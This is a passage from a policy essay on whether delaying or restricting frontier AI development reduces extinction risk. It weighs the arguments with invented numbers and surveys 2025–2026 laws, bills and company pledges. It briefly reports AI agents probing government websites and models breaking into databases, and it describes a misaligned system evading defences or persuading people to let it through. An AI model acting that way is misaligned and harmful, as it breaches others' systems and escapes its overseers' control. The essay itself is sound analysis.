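Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay is about misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. A criminal can misuse a model only after getting access to it. If open-weight models trail the leading models by four months, keeping a dangerous model from the public delays the criminal by about four months.

People could lose control of an AI system before anyone outside the company has used it. The first system that its developers can't control will probably be among the most capable in the world, and they may already be using it for their own research. Restricting who can obtain it later wouldn't prevent this. The risk depends on how fast the leading companies move and what they check before each step. How much a government can slow those companies doesn't depend on how far open-weight models lag behind. If the followers learn partly from the leaders' published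 methods and model outputs, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too.

Even small delays could be valuable. Suppose an extra year of work before dangerous AI arrives would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. One day would then remove about 0.027% of it, slightly more than the skeptic's limit of 0.024% for a billion dollars. Governance work would therefore pass that limit if a billion dollars bought one day of delay on average, or a 1% chance of a four-month delay. If the extra year would remove only a hundredth of the risk, a billion dollars would have to buy about nine days.

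The skeptic can reply that delay is useless if companies use the time to make their models more capable in private. The short lag also limits how long a careful company can wait on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first company to build a dangerous system decides the outcome, and that the leader is four months ahead. The risk would be 8% if the leader went ahead today, and each month of extra safety work would lower it by one percentage point. If its less careful rival built the system first, the risk would be 12%. Waiting three months would therefore lower the risk to 5%, but waiting five would let the rival finish first and raise it to 12%. So the few months that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also roughly the longest pause that one company can safely take. A slowdown that covered both companies wouldn't have this limit.

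A slowdown does have to last, though, and the point about escalation applies to extinction as well. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would have to hold for about fourteen years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would bring the same capability within reach of smaller and smaller groups, so inspectors who began with a few data centres would end up watching many. It is reasonable to doubt that governments would keep this up. But a slowdown that collapsed after one year would still have delayed superintelligence by far more than a day, unless the collapse set off a rush that cancelled the delay.

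### Claims that restrictions backfire

A policy can delay AI for less time than its supporters hope without making extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the stronger claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Like any estimate of a policy's effect, this claim is a comparison of the risk with restrictions and the risk without them.

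They qualified it in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. They object that it would concentrate the market and so worsen the risks of AI as a normal technology. But if AI is a normal technology, the extinction risk that restrictions could worsen is presumably already small.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that we live in a world where superintelligence is possible and hard to control. They put the risk of extinction at 50% in that world and 0.01% in the normal world. If restrictions cut the risk by a fiftieth in the dangerous world and doubled it in the normal one, the overall risk would fall by about 0.09 percentage points. To cancel the benefit, restrictions would have to make extinction about twelve times as likely in the normal world. If they only doubled it, the two effects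 would balance if the chance of the dangerous world were about 1%. So whether restrictions raise the risk of extinction depends on how likely the dangerous world is, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate that kind of probability.

They also describe how restrictions could make superintelligence itself more dangerous. Developers who don't trust users may leave safety decisions to the AI, give it access to more private data so it can judge people's intentions, and build large teams of AI agents under their own control. These choices would give AI systems more power. The warning is useful to anyone designing safeguards, but companies can make the same choices without any restrictions, and a limit on how fast capabilities grow wouldn't require them.

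A skeptic might be more concerned with existential risk in general, which includes catastrophes that people would survive. If restrictions let one government or company control advanced AI, for example, the result could be a permanent dictatorship. That may be a strong reason to oppose some restrictions, but it isn't a reason to think they would fail to prevent extinction.

*AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that government involvement is likely to worsen the most dangerous parts of AI, because governments neglect distant dangers, compete violently with each other and favour small, well-organised groups. The National Environmental Policy Act is a precedent for part of this worry. American environmentalists won the right to make agencies study the effects of new projects, and opponents of wind farms and power lines later used the same reviews to delay those projects.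 But these incentives mainly show that governments will regulate badly if left to themselves. Showing that campaigning for a particular rule does harm would require comparing what the government would do with and without the campaign. The essay also asserts that no government would consider regulating misalignment, which was no longer true by the end of 2026.

Safety work has already had some effects that its supporters may regret. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* says that people worried about AI contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It still gives about a 60% chance that safety efforts so far have done more good than harm, though this is a guess and not a properly considered view. The guess covers technical work as well as governance, and a bad effect from founding a company in 2010 or 2015 is weak evidence about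 the effect of funding an inspector now.

Luke Muehlhauser is reported second-hand as saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. This judgment rests on causal estimates too, because he has to imagine what would happen with and without each measure. His job gives him more practice at this than most people have, but he has no record of past AI catastrophes to check his answers against. His remark also allows for exceptions. If he turned down 95 proposals out of 100 and funded the other five, it would describe careful grantmaking, and the value of more money would depend on how many proposals like those five remained.

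### Laws, promises and pauses

Governments and companies did a good deal in 2025 and 2026 that skeptics could have called unrealistic a few years earlier. The measures differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks |
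| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Largely the same duties as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and external auditors |
| US–China dialogue | Voluntary | Warnings about incidents, exchange of testing practices |
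| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Power to block models and limit the growth of capabilities |

None of the binding laws here limits how capable a model can be. They mostly require companies to assess dangers, write down how they will manage them and report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in the laws of all three American states.

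The European law shows that a government can impose duties on foreign companies that want to sell in its market. But those duties apply to models that companies put on the market, so they may not reach a system that a developer uses only for its own research. New York's law, like California's, addresses internal use more directly. Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and that current guidance makes these quarterly. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its extra duties fall on companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The state's attorney general announced a special enforcement unit in November 2026. The summaries may alert officials to a dangerous internal system, but nobody yet knows whether companies will recognise the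 danger in time or what the state would do about it.

California's SB 53 has the longest record of the three, about a year. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may mean they act too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and lets government bodies check it. Models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Reports of such incidents could help people judge how large the risk is and which measures work, though they reduce the risk only if someone acts on them.

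The history of SB 53 also counts against confident predictions that nobody will adopt safety rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Wiblin, he supported SB 53 in 2025 after seeing what new reasoning models could do. Ball favours measures that prevent everyday harms as well as catastrophes. People who disagree about extinction can support such measures for different reasons.

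Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits, but these begin only in 2028, according to Tam's *United States* (November 2026), a legal summary. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, have promised something similar much sooner. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that quotes the White House, they agreed at a follow-up meeting in December to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish a plan for technical controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This plan addresses loss of control, and nearly all the leading American developers have accepted it in principle. But the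 accord is voluntary, and the quality of the audits is unknown.

Companies have broken earlier promises when competition made them hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the skeptics who say nobody will adopt a solution that requires a large sacrifice, and it fits the prediction from the example of the leader and its rival. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, Sputnik reports. The two decisions are compatible, since a company that would fall behind by stopping alone has good reason to want its rivals to stop too. But endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody has to carry it out.

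Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had, on its own, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported another pause, after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. These pauses are evidence that a leading company will accept some delay for safety while its rivals keep working. But a two-week pause would use up only a small part of a four-month lead. The pauses don't show what OpenAI would do if stopping meant falling behind, or whether the safeguards it added would work on a much more capable model.

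Cooperation between states has gone less far. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US and Chinese governments would meet by November. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

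Cowen wrote in 2023 that he saw no options for international cooperation on AI. The dialogue is some evidence that he was too pessimistic, because a warning channel could stop an accident from becoming a war. But neither country has accepted a limit on its own AI or agreed to inspections, and Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A treaty to halt development would still require a large political change.

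### Bills that would limit development

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or the resources the company puts into developing them.

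California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released similar recommendations in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would give the state emergency powers to shut down dangerous models and let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. The recommendations are not yet law.

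A ban on recursive self-improvement may be hard to write. Lorica (2026), who puts the odds of an AI catastrophe on the low side, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what such a ban would prohibit. A company might use a coding agent to improve its training software, or let an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without a clear definition, nobody could say whether either was illegal. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids the problem because officials could limit inputs, such as computing power, without deciding what counts as self-improvement. They would still have to find hidden computing power, and a limit on inputs wouldn't stop companies from using the same chips more efficiently.

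A more serious objection is that the bill may act too slowly. It would give the Commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay four months behind the best models, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best more than a year before those measures begin. The bill's limits would still apply to much more capable systems, which probably pose most of the extinction risk, but they would be too late if such systems had already caused a catastrophe.

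The bill may also fail, so a skeptic would ask whether extra work could improve its chances enough. If a law like this would remove 1% of extinction risk, a billion dollars would have to raise its chance of passing by 2.4 percentage points to reach the skeptic's limit. If it would remove 5%, half a point would be enough. A billion dollars would be an enormous budget for one bill. Campaigners can get some evidence about the bill's chance of passing from votes and polls, but they have almost no evidence about how much of the risk the law would remove. A skeptic who accepts that the bill's chances can be improved could still hold that the law would remove only a tiny share of the risk, but would then have to explain why neither inspections nor the power to block a model would do much.

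### The record of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to invest in resilience. Their 2026 essay points to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing security updates, and governments didn't restrict computers. Automated tools have long found flaws faster than any human, and they became part of the defence because defenders had them too.

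This record is encouraging, but it comes mainly from companies protecting their own products over many years. The record of government policy is worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor called it "underwhelming" in a 2026 essay. The federal government had not yet taken concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. They describe restrictions on AI companies as "tractable" because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience needs Congress, several agencies, local governments and private companies to act together. They therefore concede that the policy they oppose is easier to enact than the one they want, but maintain that resilience would do more good if governments achieved it.

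AI is also making one of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor praise harder to maintain. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Developers publish a fix before they ship it, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Developers could respond by shipping updates faster or publishing less, so resilience could still work. But defenders have to keep adapting, much as Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who enforce restrictions must.

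Resilience is less clearly useful against extinction than against crime, because half of what resilience means is recovery, and nobody can recover from extinction. It could still help by stopping an attack or by letting some people survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse would also protect against misaligned AI. That is plausible for a system that needs to break into computers or order dangerous biological material. A laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whether a terrorist or an AI placed it.

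The protection would be weaker against a system much more capable than the defenders. Such a system could look for an unprotected route or persuade someone to let it through. Defenders would probably rely on AI systems of their own, which might be misaligned too. No one has tested any of these defences against such a system, so the estimate that resilience lowers extinction risk, like the estimates for alignment research, is not based on such tests.

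Some forms of resilience could raise the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups and expect the first three to help no matter what AI turns out to be. The fourth includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition between developers. They accept that the measures in this group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. However, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

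Suppose that half of extinction risk comes from scenarios in which an AI has to break into protected systems or make a pathogen, and that spending a billion dollars on defences would stop one such attempt in a hundred. That would remove 0.5% of the risk, about twenty times the skeptic's limit. These numbers are invented, but anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that resilience protects against misaligned AI has to explain why the true figure is so much lower, or give up the claim that little can be done. Someone who thinks resilience would achieve nothing against misaligned AI can remain pessimistic, but can't also offer resilience as the answer to extinction risk.

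The American record suggests that other people won't pay for resilience just because it also protects against ordinary criminals and natural pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are under-defended today, and they consider the AI companies' own security programmes important but insufficient. A donor could pay people to find and fix flaws in a hospital's computers without waiting for Congress to adopt a better way of making decisions, which a donor can't buy.
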